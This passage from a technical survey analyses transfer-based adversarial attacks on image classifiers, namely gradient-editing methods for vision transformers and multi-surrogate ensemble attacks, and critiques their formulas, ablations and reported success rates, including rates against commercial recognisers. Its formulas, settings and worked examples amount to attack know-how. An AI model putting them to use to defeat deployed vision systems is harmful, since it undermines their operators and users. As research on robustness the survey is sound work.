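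The reasons given for blaming mild gradients also have problems. One reason is that small gradients produce small updates, which make the attack overly sensitive to details of the surrogate, but a sign step ignores the gradient's size. Another is that small gradients may vanish before they reach the early layers, but GNS should make this worse because it shrinks them further.

Varying the threshold in the full attack gave another odd result. At $u = -1$, GNS edits only the channels with the smallest average gradients and, according to the printed formula, typically shrinks them by less than a quarter. This should hardly affect the input gradient, yet the average success rate was 71.5%, compared with 62.4% for HFA alone and 73.2% at $u = 1$. Either the channels with small gradients have a surprisingly large influence, or the code changes the gradients more than the formula implies.

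An attacker could apply both TGR and GNS, because TGR compares tokens within a channel and GNS compares channels with each other. Suppose one channel's gradients at four tokens are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and most other channels have much larger gradients. TGR removes the 1 and the 10 because they are the extremes within the channel, while GNS shrinks all four because the channel is mild compared with the others.

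Both explanations could be true if overfitting comes from tokens that stand out within their channel and from channels that are weak overall. But Zhu and colleagues argue that TGR's extreme gradients are not the main cause of poor transfer. Their removal test doesn't establish this, because it appears to separate channels by their average size, while TGR removes individual tokens. A fair test would remove the same share of the total gradient from large and small entries, once across tokens and once across channels, without scaling.

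### Rescaling across layers

Ming, Ren and colleagues agree with the premise behind TGR that large token gradients cause overfitting, but argue that setting them to zero discards useful features. Their 2024 attack, adaptive token tuning (ATT), introduced in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, shrinks them instead. ATT also takes the neighbouring layer into account because, they argue, the input gradient can drift away from its original direction if one layer's edit ignores the others.

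Let $\Phi_l$ be the variance of the token gradients in layer $l$, for one part of the block. ATT multiplies the largest token gradient there by

$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\Phi_l/\Phi_{l+1}}\right),$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. At the attention map, it does the same to every entry in the row and column of the largest. The backward pass reaches layer $l+1$ first, so its variance is already available. If the variance grows from there to layer $l$, the factor falls below one half.

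With equal variances, the gradients 1, 2, 3 and 10 become 1, 2, 3 and 5. If layer $l$ has four times the variance of layer $l+1$, the factor is 0.49 and the last entry becomes 4.9. Even a variance 100 times as large lowers the factor only to 0.41. At this setting, the cross-layer adjustment is very slight unless the variance changes sharply between layers.

It helped more than expected from this arithmetic. The table averages results over the same four surrogates and compares fixed halving with the adaptive factor. The full ATT in the last row adds weakening factors for each part of the block, but not patch dropping.

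| Version | Other ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 74.0% | 56.7% | 33.8% |
| Fixed halving | 77.0% | 62.3% | 40.0% |
| Adaptive factor | 78.8% | 64.8% | 41.1% |
| Full ATT | 80.4% | 67.6% | 43.8% |

Halving the largest gradients already beats TGR, which suggests they carry some transferable information. But TGR also scales whole modules and removes the smallest gradients, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of halving instead of zeroing. The variance doesn't reliably predict transfer either. Larger values of $\lambda$ made it more even across layers without always improving transfer, and Ming and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory linking lower variance to transferability.

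ATT also cuts the gradient through the attention map in the deepest layers, as PNA does in every layer. Varying the number of cut layers had little effect, changing average success by less than one point on ViT-B/16 and PiT-B and by less than two on CaiT-S/24. Visformer-S did best with no layers cut. For each surrogate, Ming and colleagues chose the number of cut layers by attack success rate and also tuned the weakening factors. An attacker would have to choose these settings without the target's results.

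The third component, self-paced patch dropping, replaces PatchOut's random choice of patches. Before the attack, ATT scores each patch by multiplying the features in the second-to-last layer by their gradients, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. At step $t$ of $T$, a patch with score $c$ has the working score

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1 - c),$$

and the chance of keeping its perturbation rises with $c_t$. A patch with $c = 0.2$ has a working score of 0.92 at the first of ten steps, 0.6 at the fifth and 0.2 at the last. The attack therefore perturbs nearly everything at first and later concentrates on the important patches.

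This raised success by 3.5 points on average compared with ATT using PatchOut. Some of the gain could come from dropping more patches rather than choosing them better. Ming and colleagues describe PatchOut as discarding 130 patches and set ATT to discard at least as many, but PatchOut keeps 130 and discards only 66.

The main ablations are unreliable. One removes ATT's edits to the attention map, QKV and MLP in turn, and another does the same with its three gradient strategies. The success rates in the two ablations are almost identical for all four surrogates. At least one set of labels must be wrong, so neither ablation can show which part of ATT matters most.

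ATT's advantage also nearly disappears on adversarially trained ViTs. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, ATT with patch dropping fooled an ordinary DeiT-S on 93.7% of images, and TGR with PatchOut fooled it on 85.1%. On an adversarially trained DeiT-S, which misclassified 13.9% of the clean images, the rates were 28.8% and 27.7%.

### Weighting tokens by their activations

TGR, GNS and ATT use only the gradients to determine what to weaken. In *TESSER*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) also use the surrogate's activations. They assume that a token with a long activation vector usually represents something meaningful, such as part of an object, and that different models respond more similarly to such tokens than to the background.

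TESSER measures the length of each token's vector, rescales the lengths within a layer to $\hat\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the token's gradient by

$$s_i = \gamma + \lambda(1 - \hat\alpha_i).$$

The stated aim is to preserve the gradients of important tokens and suppress the rest, but the printed formula does the reverse. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the values for the attention map of ViT-B/16, tokens with lengths 2, 4 and 10 get weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the token with the strongest activation loses the most gradient. If the code follows the formula, the good results are evidence against the explanation that preserving the gradients of important tokens helps.

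The theoretical argument for TESSER also depends on giving important tokens more weight. Guesmi and Shafique assume that the surrogate's and target's gradients are better aligned at these tokens and conclude that the weighting improves overall alignment. However, the printed weights are smaller for important tokens. Even with the weights reversed, the conclusion wouldn't follow in general, because the alignment of the summed gradients also depends on the lengths of the individual gradients and how they combine.

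TESSER adds two other edits, and their order matters for combining attacks. One scales down the gradient in each part of the block by a fixed factor and cuts the attention map's gradient in deep layers, following ATT. The factors depend on the surrogate. On ViT-B/16 they are 0.45 for the attention map, 0.5 for QKV and 0.7 for the MLP, which weakens the MLP gradient much less than TGR's factor of 0.25.

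The other edit, spectral smoothness regularization, applies a 3 × 3 Gaussian blur to the perturbed image before it enters the surrogate. By the chain rule, this also blurs the gradient, as TI-FGSM does with a far larger kernel. Even with such a small kernel, the effect depends heavily on the Gaussian's standard deviation. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel along a row keeps 57% of its strength at a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 16% at 0.7 and 4% at 0.8.

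Like TI-FGSM's blur, this one helps most against defended models. Widening it from 0.5 to 0.8 raised average success across the four surrogates from 47.0% to 57.4% on adversarially trained CNNs and from 71.1% to 75.0% on ordinary CNNs. Success on ViTs fell slightly with three surrogates and rose with Visformer-S. In example images, the blur lowered the share of high-frequency energy in the perturbation from 52–55% to 45–47%. ATT's share was 53–56%, so the token weights barely affected the frequency content.

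The next table compares the attacks without patch dropping, using the same surrogates and targets. The figures for the older attacks are identical in the papers on TGR, ATT and TESSER, so the later papers probably reused them.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Other ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 49.8% | 36.4% | 21.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 61.2% | 47.5% | 31.5% |
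| PNA | 1 | 65.2% | 49.4% | 29.3% |
| TGR | 1 | 74.0% | 56.7% | 33.8% |
| ATT | 1 | 80.4% | 67.6% | 43.8% |
| TESSER | 1 | 85.0% | 74.4% | 53.6% |

TESSER's average success rate is 4.6 points higher than ATT's on ViTs other than the surrogate, and 6.8 points higher on ordinary CNNs. Guesmi and Shafique claim leads of 7.2 and 10.9 points, but they include the surrogate in TESSER's ViT average of 86.88% and exclude it from ATT's. Their claimed lead on CNNs doesn't match the success rates they report for individual targets.

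Part of the remaining lead comes from the blur. When the blur's standard deviation is 0.5 for every surrogate, TESSER leads ATT by 3.5 points on ordinary CNNs and 3.2 on adversarially trained ones. TESSER is also faster, taking 0.52 seconds per image on ViT-B/16 compared with 0.93 for ATT.

The ablation of the token weights overstates their effect. Attack success on ViTs rises from 49.9% with no gradient edits to 86.88% with edits to the attention map, QKV and MLP, but the first figure matches MI-FGSM's result with ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate, while the second is an average over four surrogates. Editing only the attention map gives 80.1%, the highest success rate for any single part. Editing the MLP as well raises this to 83.3%, and including QKV adds the remaining 3.6 points.

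### Enhancing shared features and suppressing the rest

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, object that TGR and GNS modify gradients based only on their size, regardless of whether those gradients reflect something specific to the surrogate. Their attack, COGO, strengthens image content that they expect different ViTs to rely on and weakens gradients that they associate with the surrogate's own design.

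COGO also differs from HFA in how it treats frequencies. The COGO paper argues that ViTs may be vulnerable to high-frequency changes, but that their responses vary from model to model. Middle and low frequencies carry shape and structure, which ViTs trained on the same data use in similar ways. COGO therefore adds noise to the perturbed image, converts it to frequencies and multiplies each one by $1 + \gamma E$, where $E$ is its normalised strength. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so those grow the most.

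COGO then applies HFA's mask, which has the opposite effect. If the lowest frequency has $E = 1$, the enhancement multiplies it by $1 + \gamma$ and the mask multiplies it by ¼. The highest frequencies pass through almost unchanged. Unless $\gamma$ is above 3, low frequencies are still weaker in the surrogate's input than in the original image, so COGO mostly softens HFA's emphasis on high frequencies instead of reversing it.

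Gao and colleagues suppress gradients at QKV, using a method that depends on the type of surrogate. For efficient designs such as Visformer and PiT, they look for redundant channels. They sample pairs of channels and measure how similar their gradients are, using correlation and mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. Each time a pair exceeds a threshold on either measure, they lower the weights of its channels by a fixed amount, down to a minimum of 0.1. If the amount were 0.1, a channel penalized six times would keep 40% of its gradient.

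All of these measurements come from the surrogate. Two channels with similar gradients may be redundant, but may also both respond to a feature that every model uses. Redundancy alone doesn't show that a gradient is specific to one model, so this part of COGO has the same limitation that Gao and colleagues criticise in TGR and GNS.

The other type covers models such as DeiT, which have an extra token for knowledge learned from another network. COGO multiplies the gradient of such tokens by

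$$c = \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert G_{\text{extra}}\rVert_2}{\lVert G_{\text{primary}}\rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The ratio can't be negative, so $c$ is never below 0.5. It also rises with the extra token's share of the gradient, from 0.73 when the two lengths are equal to 0.95 when the extra gradient is three times as long. COGO therefore suppresses these gradients least where they dominate, which is where suppression should matter most.

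The tests used ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, half the usual limit in these papers, so the success rates aren't comparable with those above. Gao and colleagues report that COGO improved on GNS-HFA by an average of 7.2% against ViTs and 2.3% against CNNs. Its gains over ATT were larger, at 10.1% and 10.5%. The small gain over GNS-HFA on CNNs is consistent with COGO's design, which is based on what ViTs have in common.

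These tests also provide a separate check on GNS-HFA. With Visformer-S as the surrogate, it fooled five other ViTs on 59.0% of images on average, compared with 42.0% for TGR. The averages were 67.3% versus 47.2% on ordinary CNNs and 43.3% versus 17.7% on adversarially trained ones, so GNS-HFA's lead over TGR holds at the smaller budget. COGO's average gains imply that GNS-HFA also beat ATT on both ViTs and CNNs, but GNS-HFA computes 20 gradients per step and ATT computes one.

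## Combining gradients from several models

With only one surrogate, the attacker has to guess which gradient signs are wrong for the target. A second surrogate provides some evidence. In the three-pixel example, the surrogate's gradient was (0.8, −0.05, 0.02), and the attack failed because the second sign was wrong. If the attacker also has a model with gradient (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), the two gradients add up to (1.0, 0.25, 0.12). All three signs are now positive, so the attack raises the target's loss by the maximum of 0.8ε. The second model helps because it resembles the target at the second pixel, but the attacker can't check this resemblance in advance.

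### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, list three ways to combine surrogates into one loss. Let $z_k$ be the logits of surrogate $k$, $p_k$ the probability it gives the true class $y$, and $w_k$ weights that add up to 1. The losses are

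$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\log\sum_k w_k p_k, \qquad L_{\text{logit}} = -\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)_y, \qquad L_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k.$$

Averaging losses is the same as averaging gradients, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Averaging probabilities also produces a weighted average of the surrogates' loss gradients $g_k$, but with different weights:

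$$\nabla L_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k p_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k p_k}.$$

Suppose there are two classes and the attack has fooled one surrogate, which gives the true class a probability $p$ of 0.1, but not the other, which gives it 0.99. Suppose also that both models' logits respond equally strongly to the pixels. The cross-entropy gradient is proportional to $1-p$, so averaging losses gives the fooled model 90 times as much influence as the other. Averaging probabilities reduces this to about nine times, and averaging logits gives both models equal influence.

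When an attack averages the models' losses, a model it has already fooled can determine most of each step. This may be why averaging logits works better. Xiong and colleagues use logit averaging as their baseline because it had outperformed the other two methods in earlier tests.

### Differences in scale

Averaging logits removes the effect of each model's confidence, but a model whose logits respond more strongly to the pixels still has more influence. The same problem arises when the attacker adds gradients directly. Suppose a CNN's gradient at two pixels is (10, −4) and a ViT's is (−0.5, 2). The sum is (9.5, −2), which has the same signs as the CNN's gradient, so the ViT has no effect on the step.

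If the attacker first divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values (L1 normalisation), the gradients become (0.71, −0.29) and (−0.2, 0.8). They add up to (0.51, 0.51), so both signs are positive. The sign at each pixel now comes from the model whose normalised gradient is larger in magnitude there. The normalisation in MI-FGSM doesn't have this effect, because it rescales the gradient after the surrogates have been combined.

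Equal influence isn't always better, since normalising also amplifies a model whose gradient is mostly noise. An attacker can choose the weights instead. The self-attention gradient attack (SAGA), which Mahmood and colleagues proposed in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), combines the two gradients as

$$g = \alpha_C\, g_{\text{CNN}} + \alpha_V\,\varphi\odot g_{\text{ViT}}.$$

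The constants $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_V$ balance the two models. The map $\varphi$ combines the ViT's attention weights across all its layers and multiplies the result by the pixel values, so the ViT has more influence where it attends. Because $\varphi$ has no negative entries, it can't reverse the signs of the ViT's gradient and can only change which model's gradient dominates at each pixel.

SAGA was designed for a white-box attacker who has the weights of both models in an ensemble defence. The ensemble is the target, so fooling it doesn't show that the perturbation would transfer to a third model.

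### Visiting one surrogate at a time

Xiong and colleagues argue that plain averaging ignores how much the surrogates' gradients differ, which leads the attack to poor local maxima. Their method, the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE), borrows a technique from the training of networks. At each step, it computes the ensemble gradient $\bar g(x_t)$ and then makes a series of small inner moves. Each move picks a random surrogate $k$ and uses

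$$\tilde g_m = \nabla L_k(\tilde x_m) - \nabla L_k(x_t) + \bar g(x_t),$$

where $\tilde x_m$ is the image after $m$ inner moves. The attack adds up these corrected gradients over the inner moves, returns to $x_t$, and uses the total for the real step.

Suppose two surrogates have gradients of 3 and −1 at some pixel of $x_t$, so the average is 1. After an inner move, their gradients are 3.5 and −0.8. Picking the first surrogate gives 3.5 − 3 + 1 = 1.5, and picking the second gives −0.8 + 1 + 1 = 1.2. Without the correction, the choice would have been between 3.5 and −0.8. The mean over both choices is 1.35 either way. (This holds exactly only if $\bar g$ is an average of loss gradients. The experiments average logits.)

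The correction therefore removes noise that comes from picking surrogates at random. Plain averaging has no such noise because it runs every surrogate at every step, so variance reduction alone can't explain why SVRE beats plain averaging. The inner moves are a more likely reason. With four surrogates, SVRE makes 16 inner moves of 1.6 levels each, enough to take a pixel to the limit of the 16-level budget. SVRE thus adds up gradients from points well ahead of the current image, much as the look-ahead attacks do with a single surrogate.

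With these inner moves, each step computes 36 gradients (four for the ensemble and two for each of the 16 moves), compared with four for plain averaging.

Xiong and colleagues attacked each of four CNNs using the other three as surrogates, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. SVRE raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM from 84.1% to 93.6%. With all four as surrogates, it raised the success rate against three adversarially trained CNNs from 44.0% to 54.2%. Xiong and colleagues also ran plain averaging for more steps, up to SVRE's total of 360 gradients, and its success rate fell. Extra steps therefore don't explain SVRE's gain, but extra sampling might, since they didn't try computing the additional gradients at random neighbours of the image.

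### Adaptive weights and a disagreement filter

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, proposed AdaEA, which tests each surrogate's gradient on the other surrogates. It takes a trial sign step along the gradient of surrogate $i$ and measures the resulting loss $s_{k,i}$ of every surrogate $k$. The score of surrogate $i$ is

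$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}},$$

where $K$ is the number of surrogates and $\beta$ is 10. The denominator is the loss that surrogate $k$ reaches after a step along its own gradient. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which AdaEA uses to average the logits.

The softmax exaggerates modest differences in score. If surrogate A's step brings B's loss to 50% of what B's own step achieves, and B's step brings A's loss to 30%, A scores 5 and B scores 3, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

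AdaEA's second component removes the gradient at pixels where the surrogates disagree. Each surrogate's gradient at a pixel is a vector of three values, one per colour channel, and AdaEA computes the cosine between these vectors for every pair of surrogates. If the average is −0.3 or lower, AdaEA sets the gradient there to zero, and the pixel doesn't change in that step unless the attack uses momentum.

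This filter should do very little with four surrogates. The average pairwise cosine of four vectors is never below −1/3, so the filter would remove a pixel only if the vectors almost cancelled out. With two surrogates, it would remove 35% of pixels if the vectors pointed in random directions. The formula in the paper compares the threshold with one surrogate's average cosine instead of the average over all surrogates. That would remove more pixels, so the code may work that way.

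The tests used a ResNet-18, an Inception-v3 and two small ViTs as surrogates, and CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Plain averaging fooled the targets on 27.3% of images, adaptive weights on 39.8%, the filter on 42.4%, and both together on 44.8%. On ViTs, the filter alone raised the success rate from 23.9% to 47.6%.

The gain on ImageNet was much smaller. Average success rose from 46.4% to 49.4%, with an increase of one point on CNNs and five on ViTs.

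AdaEA's benefit also depends on the mix of surrogates. The next table shows how many points it added to plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

| Surrogates | Gain on CNNs | Gain on ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Three CNNs | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Three ViTs | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Three CNNs and one ViT | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Two CNNs and two ViTs | 11.2 | 26.6 |
| One CNN and three ViTs | 5.9 | 18.3 |

The gains are largest with two surrogates of each kind. If all the surrogates have similar architectures, their gradients probably have similar sizes and directions, so adaptive weights or a filter have less to correct.

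In these experiments, SVRE did worse than plain averaging when combined with momentum (23.0% compared with 37.1%). Chen, Yin and colleagues gave SVRE four inner moves instead of the 16 that Xiong and colleagues use for four surrogates, which may have weakened it.

### Flat regions and aligned gradients

The common weakness attack (CWA) comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. They start from the peak of each model's loss nearest to the perturbed image. If model $i$ has its peak at $p_i$, the loss at $x$ falls short of the peak by about

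$$\tfrac12 (x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i),$$

where $H_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards. Assuming that sharpness and distance are unrelated, they bound the average shortfall by the average size of $H_i$ times the average squared distance to the peaks. An attack should therefore look for a point that is flat and close to every model's peak.

Each step of CWA works as follows:

1. The attacker moves the image slightly in the direction that lowers the combined loss, as other attacks that seek flat regions do.
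2. From there, the attacker visits the surrogates one after another and moves the image along each one's gradient, scaled to length 1 and accumulated with momentum.
3. The total displacement from the starting image goes into the usual momentum sum, and the attacker takes a sign step.

Visiting the surrogates in turn encourages their gradients to align. Suppose the attacker moves a small distance $\beta$ along surrogate 1's gradient $g_1$ and then computes surrogate 2's gradient. The result is about $g_2 + \beta H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is now the matrix of second derivatives of surrogate 2's loss. Averaging over both orders adds the term

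$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2\right) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

to the sum of the two gradients. The attack therefore moves towards points where $g_1\cdot g_2$ is larger. With gradients scaled to length 1, it increases their cosine similarity instead. OmniPatch, a 2026 attack on image segmentation models, puts a cosine-alignment term directly into its loss.

The theoretical link between alignment and distance to the peaks is weaker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give the bound

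$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x-p_i\rVert^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j,$$

where $n$ is the number of surrogates and $M$ is a constant that depends on curvature. If all the gradients point the same way, the right side is negative, but a squared distance can't be. The bound does make sense at a point where the surrogates' gradients add up to zero. There, the right side equals $\frac{M}{n}\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2$, which measures how small the gradients are instead of how well they agree.

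The step size is also a problem, because the alignment argument requires a small $\beta$ but the experiments use $\beta = 50$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the other settings suggest, a vector of length 50 changes a typical value in a 224 × 224 image by about 33 levels, twice the budget. Clipping would therefore determine much of each inner move.

In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the part of CWA that encourages alignment raised success on ViT-B/16 by nearly 30 points over MI-FGSM. They also report an improvement of about 40 points against adversarially trained ResNets. CWA computes twice as many gradients per step as plain averaging, but still beat the other attacks when limited to half as many steps.

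Four of the six surrogates were ordinary ResNets, and the other two were a ResNet-50 and a transformer, both adversarially trained. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ResNets otherwise drown out information from these two. The large gains on defended targets may therefore depend on including a defended surrogate with a design similar to the target's.

### Keeping the surrogates' differences

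SVRE and AdaEA both try to reduce disagreement between surrogates. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this discards useful diversity, especially when the ensemble mixes architectures. The paper's attack, SMER, updates the image with one surrogate at a time in random order, so each makes its own contribution. It also uses reinforcement learning to adjust each surrogate's weight according to how well the attack does.

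Theory gives some support for diversity. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on how much an ensemble attack loses when it transfers. They recommend using more surrogates, with greater diversity among them, and making them less complex if the attack overfits. They tested this advice on 54 models.

An attacker can follow the advice to pick very different surrogates and still use AdaEA's filter, which only changes how their gradients are combined. The filter ignores pixels where the surrogates' gradients disagree. But if the target resembles only one surrogate, this may discard useful parts of that surrogate's gradient.

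### Using the regions a model ignores

NAMEA is a recent attempt to combine diversity with a stable direction. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), Zou, Liu and colleagues suggest that CNNs and ViTs rely on different parts of an image, so regions that matter little to one may matter to the other.

As evidence, they took 1,000 images and used noise to cover the regions that matter most to a ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points on CNNs but by less than 10 on ViTs. This fits their explanation, but the same pattern would appear if ViTs were simply more robust to missing regions, whichever regions they normally rely on.

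NAMEA finds a surrogate's important regions with Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a late layer by how strongly it affects the score of the true class. Grad-CAM then adds the weighted maps into a heat map over the image, and NAMEA counts a pixel as attended if its heat is at least 0.6.

At every step, the attack makes two altered versions of the current image and updates each of them 16 times. Both versions use the same randomly chosen surrogate at each inner update:

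1. On the first version, the attacker computes the ordinary gradient and takes a sign step.
2. On the second version, the attacker replaces the surrogate's attended region with random noise, computes the gradient and takes a sign step. The surrogate has to rely on what is left.
3. After 16 updates, the attacker merges the last gradient from each version.

The merging formula is

$$g = g_{\text{att}} + g_{\text{non}}\odot(1-M),$$

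where $g_{\text{att}}$ comes from the first version, $g_{\text{non}}$ from the second, and $M$ is 1 in the attended region and 0 elsewhere. Inside the attended region, only the ordinary gradient counts. Outside it, the two add up. If they are 0.1 and −0.4 at a pixel outside the region, the merged gradient is −0.3, so the masked version decides which way the pixel moves.

According to these formulas, both gradients in the merge come from the last surrogate the inner loop picked. The other surrogates affect the step only by determining where on the loss surface the attacker computes those gradients. Momentum then combines gradients from different surrogates over the ten steps. SVRE, by contrast, adds up the gradients from all its inner moves.

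NAMEA also rescales $g_{\text{non}}$ during the backward pass. In the middle third of a CNN's layers, it multiplies the gradient at layer $l$ of $L$ by

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2\,\frac{L}{l},$$

so earlier layers in that range get a larger boost. In a ViT, it shrinks the channels whose gradients are smaller than average, with nearly the same tanh rule as GNS-HFA.

### Results and cost

Zou and colleagues used two small ViTs, a ResNet-18 and an Inception-v3 as surrogates. The next table gives success rates for ImageNet attacks built on MI-FGSM, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The gradient totals are based on each method's design and usual settings, with one gradient counted for each surrogate run.

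| Attack | Gradients per image | Nine ViTs | Eight CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40 | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| SVRE | 360 | 37.1% | 51.5% |
| AdaEA | 80 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| CWA | 80 | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| SMER | at least 160 | 48.4% | 54.3% |
| NAMEA | 320 | 58.7% | 63.2% |

Zou and colleagues report an average of 47.6% for AdaEA on CNNs, but their rates for the eight individual CNNs average 50.9%. AdaEA therefore beats plain averaging on CNNs by 4.6 points, not 1.3.

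NAMEA's count comes from computing two gradients at each of 16 inner updates, over ten steps. NAMEA also needs 160 short backward passes for Grad-CAM. SMER's count also assumes 16 inner updates, and learning the weights adds to it. With random resizing added to all three attacks, NAMEA took 0.91 seconds per image, SMER 0.70 and plain averaging 0.03. NAMEA thus took about 30 times as long as plain averaging, although it computes only eight times as many gradients.

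The number of gradients can't be the whole explanation, since SVRE uses more gradients than NAMEA but succeeds far less often. However, the table doesn't show what plain averaging could achieve with 320 gradients spread over nearby images.

Another way to use more computation is to add surrogates. With random resizing, plain averaging over four surrogates fooled the 17 targets on 56.4% of images on average. Eight surrogates raised this to 72.0%, using 80 gradients per image. One of the eight, ConViT-B, is also a target, but this overlap can account for at most 2.4 of the 15.6 points gained. NAMEA reached 80.4% with four surrogates and 320 gradients per image.

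The ablations support both halves of the method. Removing the masked version lowered average success by 9.2 points, and removing the ordinary version lowered it by 7.4. Each removal also halved the number of gradients, so part of the drop could come from less computation. The rescaling matters less, since removing it lowered success by only two points.

Other choices had smaller effects:

- Filling the attended region with noise worked about 2.7 points better than filling it with zeros or ones, with I-FGSM as the base attack.
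- The merging formula beat both a simple average and learned weights by about 2.7 points.
- Using a different surrogate for the masked version made almost no difference.

The last result is a little surprising because, if NAMEA worked by making a CNN use the regions that ViTs attend to, it should matter whether the same surrogate defines the mask and receives the masked image. Zou and colleagues explain that the random choice of surrogates already covers the ignored regions well enough.

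They also found that keeping only the ignored regions in the second version worked better than keeping only the attended region or only random patches. But those alternatives merged the two gradients without the mask, so the comparison changes both the regions kept and the way the gradients are merged. In a separate test, NAMEA beat a version that shuffled and rotated blocks of the image instead of masking it.

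NAMEA had a small lead over SMER against commercial image recognisers. With random resizing, NAMEA fooled Google's recogniser on 55 of 100 images, Alibaba's on 53 and Baidu's on 64, compared with 52, 48 and 61 for SMER. An attack counted as successful only if the correct answer disappeared from the recogniser's top five.

### Why the 2026 benchmark disagrees

Most of these differences disappear in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used an ensemble of only CNNs. The next table shows its averages beside those from the tests by Zou and colleagues. All the attacks build on MI-FGSM and run for ten steps. The two studies used different targets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

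| Attack | Mixed ensemble, 8/255 | Mixed ensemble, 16/255 | All-CNN benchmark, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.6% | 64.6% | 66.8% |
| SVRE | 43.8% | 68.0% | 66.2% |
| AdaEA | 47.4% | 70.7% | 67.1% |
| CWA | 42.2% | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| SMER | 51.2% | 79.3% | 65.3% |
| NAMEA | 60.8% | 85.8% | – |

Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their statement that adaptive methods beat plain averaging. AdaEA leads averaging by 0.3 points, or about three images in a thousand per target, and the other three methods do worse than averaging.

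The perturbation budget doesn't explain the difference between the studies. In the mixed ensemble, raising the budget from 8/255 to the benchmark's 16/255 widened SMER's lead over plain averaging from 8.6 to 14.7 points.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain it either. SVRE and SMER use several times as many gradients as plain averaging in any ensemble, but the extra gradients didn't improve their results in the benchmark. These gradients may still account for part of the two methods' advantage in the mixed ensemble, where they may be more useful.

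The mix of surrogates is the explanation that best fits the evidence. In AdaEA's tests on CIFAR-10, its gain on ViTs was 26.6 points with two CNN and two ViT surrogates, but 2.8 points with three CNNs. Zou and colleagues also tested an ensemble of three CNNs, using I-FGSM at 8/255. AdaEA beat SMER on both ViTs (11.3% to 9.8%) and CNNs (36.1% to 33.9%), and CWA did worst on ViTs, at 5.8%. NAMEA's lead over AdaEA on ViTs was 2.1 points, down from 15.9 with the mixed ensemble. AdaEA is also ahead of SMER in the benchmark, where CWA is last.

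CWA did only about as well as plain averaging at 8/255 in the mixed ensemble, possibly because that ensemble had no adversarially trained surrogates. CWA's original tests included two such surrogates, and its strongest results were on adversarially trained targets.

The all-CNN ensemble can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Xiong and colleagues also used only CNNs, with the same budget, base attack and number of steps as the benchmark, and SVRE beat plain averaging by 9.5 points on held-out CNNs. The benchmark's targets are more varied, which could hide a gain that is limited to similar CNNs. Its averages for single-surrogate attacks also include the surrogate itself as a target. If its ensemble averages include the surrogates too, they contain several scores close to 100% for every method, which would make the differences between methods look smaller.

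A direct test would run all six attacks on the same targets, once with four CNNs as surrogates and once with two CNNs and two ViTs. It would also let plain averaging use as many gradients as NAMEA does.

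## Gradient edits compared under one protocol

The same attack can score very differently between papers, so figures from the original papers can't be used to rank attacks. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs attacks under shared settings, with 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. The target models are four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended models.

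Most attacks use gradients from ResNet-50, and those designed for transformers use gradients from ViT. Edits to the backward pass normally run on top of MI-FGSM.

The published averages include the surrogate as a target, which understates the difference between attacks. Without the surrogate, I-FGSM's average falls from 27.7% to 21.7%, while the average for MEF, the strongest attack classed as gradient-based, falls only from 77.5% to 75.7%. All averages below exclude the surrogate.

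### From ResNet-50 to other models

The next table covers undefended targets. The benchmark doesn't list gradient counts, so these come from each method's design and usual settings.

| Attack | Gradients per step | ViT | Three other CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 7.5% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
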